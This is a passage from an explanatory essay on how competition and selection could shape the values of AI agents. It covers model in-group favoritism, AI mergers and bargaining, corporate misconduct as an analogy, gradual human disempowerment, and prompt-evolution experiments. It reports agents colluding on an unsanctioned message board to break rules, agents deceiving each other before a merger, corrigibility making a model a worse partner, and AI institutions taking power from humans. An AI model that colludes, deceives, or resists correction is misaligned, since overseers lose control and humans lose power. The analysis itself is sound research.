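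Favoritism toward related models has somewhat better support. Żatuchin cites studies in which models favored others from the same family by roughly 3 to 12 percentage points. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studies models that judge image descriptions, found that judges favored the related model in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen models. Related models tend to write alike, so the judges may still be responding to style rather than kinship. But a preference for style could have the same effect as loyalty if models helped decide which other models people bought or trained.

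### Loyalty to a label

A model can also favor whichever model it has been told it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match model names with words like "wonderful" and "terrible". GPT-4o showed no preference for its own name when it wasn't told which model it was. Once told it was ChatGPT, it matched words in ChatGPT's favor more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers told it it was a rival, its preference switched almost completely to the rival.

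The same thing happened, more weakly, when models gave advice on hiring a manager or choosing software for a hospital. Their ratings favored the option connected with their supposed identity 65.6 percent of the time, but the gap was often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect isn't universal. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), researchers swapped the model names on cyber defense plans before four evaluators rated them, so an evaluator sometimes saw its own name on another model's plan. Across 108 comparisons, the false labels changed the scores by an average of zero.

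Labels also affect how models treat each other in groups. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7 percent when they were labeled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6 percent when they were labeled as members of another. The arbitrary group names Blue and Green produced the largest drop. When the models reasoned before answering, most of the difference disappeared.

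Such favoritism can make it harder for groups to agree. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. Agents that could see each other's model family split into factions, though they gained nothing by it. Factions also formed when the researchers shuffled the family names, so the agents were following the labels rather than their actual model families. The share of groups that succeeded fell from 96 percent to 81 percent, and agents used 55 percent more text on average to reach a decision. Operators of such systems would have a good reason to hide the labels.

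Favoritism may also depend on what agents have seen others do. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents from 18 models into arbitrary groups, let them share points for ten rounds, and then offered each agent 10 points to keep or give away. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested, seeing members of the same group favor each other added about 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism. When Chen wrote a history in which groups had treated everyone equally, favoritism fell to nearly zero. Between a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider, the 11 stronger models favored the outsider, while the four smallest favored the member of their group.

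The impartial agents in the contest need to judge partners by their conduct in this way. Two of the newest models in Chen's experiment, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, split their points evenly between the groups. But Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it a scripted history of groups favoring their own, so its even split wasn't a fixed commitment to fairness.

An agent might treat a copy differently for reasons other than loyalty. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models contribute up to 10 points per round to a shared pot, and told some of them that they were playing against themselves. Being told this changed contributions by up to 4 points, in both directions. In the first experiment, three of the four models tended to contribute more with a supposed copy when told to be selfish, and less when told to serve the common good. Some models remarked that the other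 player could reason as they did. A selfish player might expect its copy to match its contribution, and a generous one might suspect its copy of planning to cheat.

Agents can also form groups that nobody assigned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which many agents used an unsanctioned message board to break rules together.

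Under Hamilton's rule, selection would favor agents that are more careful about whom they help than most of these models are. An agent that helps anyone with the right name will also help impostors, who give nothing back. Software agents can avoid this by comparing code to check whether a partner really is a copy. Strong competition between lineages could therefore turn a loose bias toward names and styles into accurate favoritism toward copies, unless the agents outside those lineages were numerous and observant enough to make such favoritism a disadvantage.

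## What happens to fairness when agents can merge their goals?

Loyal copies can rely on each other because they want the same things. Agents from different lineages could also come to rely on each other by agreeing to share goals. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggested in *trade or merge?* that two AIs could merge into one new agent with an agreed mixture of their goals. They would have little need to trust each other to keep the agreement, because neither original agent would exist after the merger.

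### Merging as a substitute for trust

Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and worry about what the other side is hiding. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds others, because the managers and staff of the larger firm still have aims of their own. Dai thinks AIs could avoid those added problems too.

1. The two agents bargain over how much weight each one's goals will get.
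2. They build the successor together, in a place both can watch.
3. Each checks that the successor will pursue the agreed mixture.
4. They transfer everything they own and know to the successor, then shut themselves down.

They could also discourage cheating in the last step by designing the successor to serve only the first agent's goals if the second agent holds back its assets. The second agent would then have a good reason to hand them over.

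Dai expects a new AI built for the merger to be easier to check than one that already exists. Each agent has to check it only once, whereas a treaty needs enforcement for as long as it lasts. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes two countries that agree the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 instead of fighting, but the first country would then be stronger and could demand more. A merger avoids this problem because the two sides no longer exist separately, so neither can make a new demand.

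Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might instead all adopt a common goal and have a trusted third party confirm the change. Dai pointed out that this process could stop once only two large groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

Agents could also unite without bargaining. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that companies stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If all the workers were AIs loyal to the chief executive, most of that cost would disappear and the company could keep growing. A country might put its whole economy under copies of one AI, perhaps loyal to a single leader, and outcompete countries that refused. Only the owner's goals count in this kind of expansion, whereas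 each party to a merger can refuse to join unless its own goals get some weight.

### Efficient but unfair

Suppose each agent has a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The successor could then maximize

*w*<sub>1</sub> × *U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> × *U*<sub>2</sub>,

where *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> are the two agents' utilities and the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> add up to 1. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Critch and Russell (2017) restate in *Servant of Many Masters*, supports this form. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. If the parties share the same beliefs about where each policy leads, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximizes such a sum for some fixed pair of weights.

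The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that serving the first party and ignoring the second is also Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, and the weights have to come from bargaining.

Suppose two agents want the same 100 units of resources. If they fought, the stronger would win nine times out of ten, and the fighting would destroy 30 units. The winner would take the remaining 70, so on average the stronger agent would get 63 and the weaker one 7.

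| Outcome | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 63 | 7 |
| Division by the odds of winning | 90 | 10 |
| Equal division of the 30 units saved | 78 | 22 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |

The stronger agent would reject equal shares because it expects more from fighting. Assadi describes the division by odds as a compromise that rational states could reach. Dividing the savings equally gives the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal (here 15 × 15). According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), this solution may be a natural one for parties to settle on.

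The deal leaves both agents better off and avoids a war, but the stronger one gets over three times as much because it would probably win a war. If fighting would destroy 90 units instead of 30, the same rule would give 54 and 46, so weaker agents do worse when war is less destructive. Agents that can merge also still have a reason to prepare for war. If the stronger agent could raise its odds of winning to 95 percent before the talks, its share would rise to 81.5. It would benefit from building the weapons to do this if they took less than 3.5 units to build, even if it never used them.

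Suppose a third group depends on the same resources but can't fight or offer anything. The successor gives this group's goals no weight, so the group gets none of the 100 units, and the successor would harm it for the smallest gain. European governments made a similar deal at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African ruler.

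The third group would do better if one of the merging agents cared about it. If the stronger agent wanted a tenth of its share to go to the group, the successor would spend 7.8 units on it. Competition tends to reduce such generosity, but a merged agent with no rivals left could keep it. Merging would therefore preserve whatever concern for the powerless the agents still had when they merged, which might be very little if they had already competed fiercely for a long time.

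### What a small weight is worth

A weighted sum can give the weaker side less than its weight suggests. If each agent values every additional unit equally, a successor with weights of 0.78 and 0.22 gives all 100 units to the stronger agent, because each unit adds more to the weighted sum there. If each agent's utility instead rises with the logarithm of its resources, so that each extra unit matters less, the same weights produce a division of 78 and 22. To get that division without logarithmic utilities, the parties would have to specify it directly. Critch lists reaching an exact target like this as an unsolved problem.

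But a small weight can be worth a lot. With weights of 0.78 and 0.22, the weaker agent gets its way on any question that matters to it over about three and a half times as much as it does to the stronger one. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) imagine giving 99.99 percent of all resources to digital minds that benefit enormously from them, and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who only wanted to maximize total welfare would lose almost nothing. Humans might consider it at least 90 percent as good as getting everything, because advanced AI would make even their small share a vast fortune.

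### Betting on beliefs

Critch and Russell show that agents with different beliefs would prefer a merger that changes the weights on their goals over time. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If they share it, each gets 20. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet. No robot with fixed weights can offer them both 27.

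In general, the successor should multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party's beliefs assigned to everything the successor has since observed. Suppose two agents start with equal weights, and one thinks an event happens 60 percent of the time while the other thinks 50 percent. If it happens in 60 of the next 100 trials, the first agent's goals get about 7.5 times as much weight as the second's. After 300 trials at the same rate, the first agent's goals get about 420 times as much.

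Selection could continue inside a merged agent and favor the values of whichever original agent predicted best. An agent that cared about animals but predicted badly would lose influence to a callous agent that predicted well. Critch suggests that this shift might feel from the inside like finding the answer to a moral question, but correctly predicting a fact, such as the color of a cake, is not evidence of having better values.

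The weights stay fixed if the parties hold the same beliefs, and agents that exchanged all their evidence before merging might come to agree. Dai had described a similar difficulty in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). Two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into an AI that counts as irrational under standard decision theory.

### Joint inspection teams

Rivals that want to keep their separate goals could share only enforcement. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman imagines two states, each run by copies from a different superorganism, that want to restrict a dangerous technology but don't trust each other. They set up inspection teams with copies from both sides. The teams work inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and both sides can check the teams' sensor readings.

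Each inspector has its own way to alert the outside world, so neither side can suppress a report. Their messages are public and too short to hide a code. The teams regularly return to an earlier saved state, which makes them forget what they have seen since. A country can therefore let them in without giving away secrets that would help a rival attack it.

This arrangement is fairer to a weak member than weights set by strength, because that member's inspectors can raise the alarm as easily as anyone else's, but the alarm helps only if others act on it. The inspection teams watch everybody but represent only the lineages in the ruling coalition. Shulman thought the same methods could unite many superorganisms into a singleton. Bostrom and Shulman describe a related idea, "treaty bots" that would permanently enforce an agreement, whether it protected minority rights or a tyranny.

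### Could the parties check what they had built?

In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers try to write harmless-looking code that does something malicious. Assadi describes the 2015 contest, in which the code was supposed to verify nuclear disarmament by comparing each object with a real warhead. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analyzed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes.

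A weaker party might not notice a trick like this in a jointly built successor. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting the less sophisticated side design a treaty bot and the more sophisticated side inspect it, but this works only if the less sophisticated side can build a good enough bot. Trained neural networks are even harder to check. *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* also expresses doubt that AIs will have explicit utility functions to combine.

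Assadi allows that AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read if this helped them coordinate. Selection would then favor minds that merge easily, which could be bad for humans. An AI that lets its owner correct it would be an unattractive partner, because the owner could later rewrite the goals the two agents had agreed on.

### Lying before the merger

Each agent would also have a reason to lie, because, as Critch notes, it can gain by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal. Suppose the weaker agent convinces the stronger one that it would get 15 units from a conflict, not 7. Peace would then appear to save only 22 units, and splitting those equally would give the stronger agent 74 and the weaker one 26, which is 4 more than the weaker agent would get if it told the truth.

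A bad reputation can't deter this lie, because neither agent will exist to make another deal. Merging might therefore reward dishonesty once, when the most is at stake, even though it makes later cheating between the two impossible. Inspection would help, but an agent could still change its real goals beforehand to become a tougher bargainer.

Merging could hurt outsiders too. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) ask whether a merged mind would have to honor the contracts of the minds that formed it. If not, an agent could escape its debts by merging.

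### Minds that don't combine

Sotala and Valpola consider a closer kind of merger, in which two brains or uploads connect directly and share memories and perhaps a single stream of thought. They think it could assure each mind that the other was fully committed to a common goal, but they list many obstacles. Two minds might both want to promote communism, then discover after joining that one meant Leninism and the other Maoism. Joining might produce new desires that neither expected. A mind might refuse to join because it valued its separate identity or had promised to keep someone's secrets. An enemy might plant a deliberately flawed mind in the group.

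Some of these objections come from good values, such as loyalty to a friend who shared a secret. But Sotala and Valpola think that if merging makes minds more productive, minds that don't care about their own identity might come to dominate.

Merging could also make a society worse at adapting to local conditions. Separate agents try things that the others consider foolish or wrong, and some of those turn out well. A merged successor could still run experiments and use different methods in different places, but it would have less reason to try anything that conflicted with its own beliefs or goals. If it was wrong, it might make the same mistake everywhere.

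### Toleration without rivals

Among humans, toleration was partly a peace agreement between groups that could neither merge nor defeat each other. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes ended decades of religious war in France by granting Protestants limited freedom of worship and letting them hold fortified towns. The crown had broken the Protestants' military power by 1629, and Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685. Elsewhere toleration lasted longer, and many people came to value it for its own sake.

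Agents that can merge don't need such agreements. Their successor would leave people free to live in ways it disapproved of only if its goals included that freedom. Humans may lose more from this than AIs. Hanson hoped that ems would respect human property because they relied on the same laws to deal with each other. If AIs merged, they would no longer need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and humans would lose that protection.

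Merging could also stop minorities from winning people over. In Critch and Russell's model, a party can gain weight by making better predictions but not by making better moral arguments. If Britain's abolitionists and slave owners had merged their goals in 1787, weighted by their power at the time, the abolitionists would have had a small weight that their arguments could never raise, and the people they wanted to free would have had almost no weight. In reality, the abolitionists persuaded others, and Parliament eventually changed the law.

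The parties could leave room for moral argument by telling the successor to pursue what each of them would want after further reflection, which fits Bostrom and Shulman's warning against making too many permanent choices early. But the stronger party would have to agree to this instruction, and it would have a reason to refuse if it expected to lose the argument.

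## What do corporations show about selection among artificial agents?

Companies already merge, open near-copies of themselves in new towns and let outsiders inspect their accounts. They also compete for customers, and many fail. Their record gives some evidence about which values competition favors when the competitors aren't individual people.

### A company as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an agent needs a representation of how the world is, an aim for how it should be, and the ability to act when the two don't match. Their motivating example in *Group Agency* (2011) is a robot. A company also qualifies, because its accounts and market research represent the world, its targets are its aims, and its staff act on them.

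A company's decisions can differ from what most of the people running it want. Suppose three directors must decide whether to recall a product, and all agree that they should recall it only if it has a fault and the fault is dangerous.

| | Is there a fault? | Would it be dangerous? | Recall the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
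| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the recall itself, the company keeps selling the product, even though most directors think it has a fault and most think such a fault would be dangerous. If the board instead votes on those two questions and applies the agreed rule, the company recalls the product, even though two of the three directors wanted to keep selling it. The company's actions depend on its procedures as well as its directors' values, so competition can select for procedures too.

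In *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that social scientists often need to attribute beliefs and aims to a group itself, although these still depend on its individual members. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List compares AI systems to companies, since both are goal-directed agents that aren't human, and tentatively argues that some AI systems, like some companies, could be responsible for what they do.

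### How companies pass on their habits

In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a company's routines to genes. A routine is a settled way of doing something, such as hiring staff or handling complaints. Companies have different routines, new employees learn them from old ones, and companies with profitable routines grow while others shrink or close. So companies roughly meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

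But companies copy themselves badly. Much of a good company's knowledge is only in its employees' heads. A franchise comes closest, because each new restaurant gets the same brand, menu and manual, but it still has to hire different people. Even if honest companies grow by 10 percent a year and dishonest ones by 5 percent, honesty dies out if more than about 4.5 percent of honest companies become dishonest each year. AI agents could copy their habits exactly, so selection among them could be far more effective, whether it favored good values or bad ones.

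Selection could also be faster among AI agents than among companies. An agent with a 2 percent advantage in each round doubles its relative size in 35 rounds. That would take 35 years if companies gain their advantage once a year, but less than nine years if AI developers replace their models every three months.

Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind would have to honor old contracts. When two companies legally merge, the survivor generally takes over the debts of both. Companies also submit to audits, but they usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client.

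### Do honest companies do better?

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) first examined the values that companies advertise. Of the large American companies in the S&P 500, 85 percent had a section on their website about their values, and 70 percent advertised integrity or something close to it. These claims had no detectable connection with profits or market value. Claiming to be honest is easy, so dishonest companies can do it too.

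They then used surveys of about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies. Employees rated how far they agreed that "Management's actions match its words" and that "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices". Among the publicly traded companies, for which financial results were available, a company one standard deviation higher in perceived integrity was 0.09 standard deviations higher in profitability and 0.19 standard deviations higher in Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets.

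Contented employees may give high marks for everything, so Guiso and colleagues also took account of answers to questions that had little to do with honesty, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. The link between integrity and performance remained. They don't claim that integrity caused the success, and a profitable company may find it easier to keep its promises. The companies had applied to appear on a list of the best places to work, so the sample probably includes few of the worst employers. The ratings also came from employees, and a company could be honest with them and still cheat outsiders.

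Guiso and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. They suggest that honesty costs money now and pays off later, and that share prices are slow to reflect its value. If so, investors who choose companies by their current share price would select against honesty even where it was profitable over a decade. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because companies with a large shareholder, who might be expected to take a longer view, scored lower on integrity.

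Competition can make dishonesty more expensive. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers' summary of their own work, reports that companies guilty of misconduct later did worse in their markets, but that the effect was significant only for companies under competitive pressure. This makes sense, since a monopoly's customers have nowhere else to go. Companies under pressure also spent more on safety and had fewer injuries.

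### Does competition between companies build trust?

Turchin argues that war between groups spreads cooperation within them. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele test a similar idea about competition between companies. A company whose employees work for the common good should beat one whose employees don't, so competition should make employees more cooperative. They measured cooperativeness by asking people whether, on the whole, others can be trusted.

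From the 1970s, American states began at different times to let banks from other states open branches. Credit became easier to get, people started more companies, and competition increased. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the share of people who said others can be trusted rose by 1.6 percentage points for every year after a state's reform, though the rise became visible only in the fourth year. In surveys that followed the same German workers from 2003 to 2013, workers' trust also tended to rise when they moved to more competitive industries and fall when they moved to less competitive ones.

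The researchers also ran an experiment in Paris. Each player had 10 euros and could put any amount into a pot shared with one partner. The pot grew by half and the partners split it equally, so a player who put in a euro got only 75 cents back. Players changed partners after each of the 19 rounds. In the ordinary version, typical contributions started at about 2 euros and fell to well below 1. In the competitive version, a pair kept its pot only if the pot was at least as large as a rival pair's. Typical contributions soon rose above 6 euros and mostly stayed there. Afterward, 67 percent of players in the competitive version said people can be trusted, compared with 51 percent in the ordinary one.

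Much of the extra cooperation may have been self-interest. If everyone else puts in 10 euros, a player in the competitive version gets 15 by doing the same and at most 10 by putting in less. In the ordinary version, a player always earns more by holding money back. So competition between groups can make helping a partner profitable, as reputation does in the helping game. Because nobody was eliminated, the experiment shows how people respond to incentives and generous partners, not how selection works. Still, the players' greater trust in people in general looks like the spillover Joyce describes, in which a habit rewarded in one setting carries over to others.

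### Where cheating wins customers

The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in 2004 that competition can spread practices that most people condemn. If one factory hires children and lowers its prices, its rivals have to match them, and an owner who would gladly pay more to employ only adults may no longer have the profits to do so. Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and people with more money are willing to pay for better conduct. This fits Buchanan and Powell's view that wide moral concern is a luxury good. But Shleifer's hope depends on incomes rising, and Hanson's digital workers would never get rich enough to pay for better conduct.

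Vehicle emissions testing is an unusually clear case of competition rewarding misconduct. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Where the rules limit competition on price, leniency is one of the few ways to attract drivers, who want their cars to pass. It benefits both the facility and the driver but harms everyone who breathes the exhaust.

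Inspection may not keep AI agents honest if they can choose who certifies their code, because inspectors will compete for their business and a lenient one may win it. The agents' trading partners would want a strict inspector, so how strict the inspection is would depend on who chooses the inspector. Partners might insist on strict checks of whether an agent keeps its contracts, but they'd have little reason to pay for a check on how it treats anyone else.

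Carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, researchers found that fiercer competition led to more cheating. They compared cars' actual emissions with the number of close substitutes a buyer could choose and with each carmaker's market share. The harm from the cheating again fell mostly on people who had no part in the sale.

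### What experiments find

In field studies, economists can't easily separate the effects of competition from those of other differences between industries, so some have run experiments. In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech had people choose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. More people saved the mouse when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave conflicting results, and some researchers questioned what the mouse experiment had measured.

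Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to settle whether competition affects moral behavior by having many teams design their own tests. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, the organizers picked 50 at random, and 45 delivered a working experiment. The organizers then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, and within each experiment to a version with or without competition.

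The designs varied widely. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10 pence for each. In the competitive version, they got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. Cheating was the number of puzzles they reported minus the number they had solved. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize in a dull computer task, then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

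Overall, competition made behavior worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person who had competed would behave worse than one who hadn't about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. The effect was clearly harmful in four designs and clearly beneficial in one. In the half of the designs that other teams had rated higher, the effect didn't meet even the researchers' looser standard of evidence.

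The differences between designs were larger than the average effect. Taking them into account, Huber and colleagues calculate that a single design of this size could plausibly give any result from −0.48 to 0.31, so we can learn very little about competition in general from the mouse experiment alone. Their own experiments are also limited, because they took place online between strangers for small stakes. They also tested whether a short spell of competition changes how people behave, whereas selection changes who remains in business. If honest companies closed, an industry could fill with dishonest ones even if no manager had been corrupted.

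### Who can see, and who can leave

These results are less contradictory than they look. Suppose a company saves 1 by treating somebody badly. That person notices with probability *q* and, having noticed, can move to a rival with probability *m*. The company then loses future profits of *V*. Bad treatment is profitable if

1 > *q* × *m* × *V*.

The table uses made-up numbers to show how competition affects both sides of this.

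| Situation | *q* | *m* | *V* | Expected loss | Is bad treatment profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with few alternatives | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Customer with several alternatives | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 1.5 | No |
| Customer in a market with very thin profits | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Bystander who buys nothing | Any | Any | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Competition makes it easier for customers to leave but reduces the profit on each one, so it may encourage honesty at first and then discourage it as competition grows stronger. Competition doesn't help the bystander at any level. The size of the harm isn't in the formula, so a company that saves 1 by harming someone has the same reason to do it whether the victim loses 3 or 300.

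We would therefore expect companies to treat people well when those people can see how the company behaves and go elsewhere, and to push costs onto everyone else. Drivers at the testing stations could see whether they had passed and could go to another station, and the stations bent the law for them. Employees see how managers behave and can often find other work, and companies whose managers were honest with them tended to have higher profits. Clients of financial advisers can leave but may not realize for years that they have bought the wrong product, and Thanassoulis (2022) lists such misselling among the kinds of misconduct that have recently led to fines.

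Since these cases suggested the pattern, they can't confirm it. A fair test would change one condition at a time. For example, a law that made companies publish their pollution should improve how they treat customers who care about pollution, but do little for neighbors who buy nothing, unless the neighbors can sue or persuade those customers to leave. Better records among AI agents would likewise raise *q* but couldn't make up for a *V* of zero.

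### The people inside

The formula leaves out the people who would have to carry out the bad treatment. Employees can refuse, tell a journalist, or go on strike, so a company that cheats has to worry about its own staff in a way that an organization staffed by loyal copies of an AI agent would not. For example, Greg Smith, a vice president at Goldman Sachs, announced his resignation in the *New York Times* and wrote that almost nothing remained of the bank's old culture of doing right by its clients. The bank disputed this.

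Human feeling may also prevent misconduct across whole markets. In Thanassoulis's model, markets with many small companies aren't vulnerable to misconduct if the dilemma provokes an emotional response. Most people would hesitate to sell a dangerous toy to a child in front of them, even if every competitor did it. Developers could give AI agents similar inhibitions, but if these reduced profits, companies would have a reason to remove them.

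Courts can also punish companies by fining them and imprisoning their managers, who usually care more about avoiding prison than about the company's profits. It's harder to punish an AI agent that owns nothing and doesn't fear being switched off. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that the first condition demands too much of current technology, and that there are other ways to check an AI's quality. It also argues that an agreement to accept liability works only if there is already a good reason to hold the signing group responsible.

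### If institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies and governments have served human interests fairly well mainly because they couldn't function without people. People influence institutions on purpose, for example by voting and boycotting, but also simply by being needed. In the United States, pay for labor equals about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and they may refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

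Governments that live on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to most of their citizens, because they need little tax from them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Kulveit and colleagues see a similar limit in culture. Ideas can spread even if they hurt the people who hold them, but a movement that ruined its followers would eventually run out of them or lose to less harmful rivals. If AIs could spread ideas without human followers, that limit would no longer apply, and an ideology hostile to humans could last much longer.

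AI would remove these protections even if nobody planned it. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to faster companies that didn't. A government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In a milder outcome, people would be comfortable but have little say in what the economy produced. In a worse one, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy. In the formula, *V* would fall toward zero for almost everybody, and most of humanity would become bystanders.

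Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about whether institutions give people what they want. They don't claim that today's institutions are just. An institution can depend heavily on people and still treat them terribly, as slave plantations did.

### Replies to Kulveit and colleagues

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that all humans would lose power this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AIs earn wages, copying would probably push those wages down to subsistence, as in Hanson's account, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson also thinks that if the AIs were aligned, the few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control, and they could then agree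 to stop. Davidson guesses that a future in which every human loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One answer is that legal ownership may not be enough to keep control. Property rights are safe only as long as a state enforces them, and a person can be nominally in charge of an institution without controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. But English kings lost that power through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against one king and beheaded him, and a revolution drove out another. If AI-run institutions have to take power from owners who know what is happening, the owners may well fight back.

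A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing, yet companies still mostly serve their interests. This is good evidence that owners can control agents they don't understand. But it shouldn't reassure anyone else, since the testing stations also served their owners well. Davidson's objection has the same limit. He gives good reasons to think that some humans would keep their power, but accepts that most might lose theirs. Those people would then have to rely on the generosity of a few owners.

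The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies sliding toward disaster without serious opposition. He compares people's reactions to AI to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. People who expect to lose their power may likewise act before they lose it, and change what happens.

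Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as strikes and protests lose their force. Jedlička's point about expectations partly answers this, because people could resist early. Strikes would cost employers nothing once they no longer need workers, but until then workers can strike for part ownership of AI companies, or for laws that protect people who have nothing left to sell.

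## What happens to cooperation when AI agents compete in experiments?

An AI agent built on a language model is easy to copy, remove or restart, so researchers can rerun a competition to see whether the honest agents survive again, which economists can't do with the companies in an industry. An agent's behavior depends partly on its weights, the numbers a developer sets by training the model, and partly on its prompt, the written instructions it starts with. Some experiments select prompts, some let simulated users choose between finished models, and some retrain the weights.

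### Selecting prompts

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 agents in a market for arithmetic. All ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged them 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

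Agents started with 1,000 units and left the market when their balance fell below zero. Each bankrupt agent was replaced by a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. In a neutral version without payments, two random agents left each round and the new prompts were rewritten from those of random agents, so rewriting could change the population but an agent's success had no effect. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

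| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per agent, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Neutral | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

The second market did not reward wrong answers, but an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in round five. Agents with prompts like "You are a silent calculator" skipped the working and lasted longer, though they usually got the answer wrong. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founder.

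The agents couldn't have planned this, because they didn't know how the market paid, received no feedback and remembered nothing between rounds. In the neutral version, rewriting alone tended to raise accuracy, though that rise could be chance. This makes the second market's result more convincing, because selection there worked against that tendency. In the market with fines, rewriting may account for part of the improvement. Many buyers can't check what they buy, so they may keep paying for wrong answers, though few would do so knowingly.

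These agents never dealt with each other. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which agents did. Groups of 12 played a version of the helping game in which donors chose how much to give and recipients received double that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice but could see some of each partner's recent behavior. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived and six new agents joined them, writing their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

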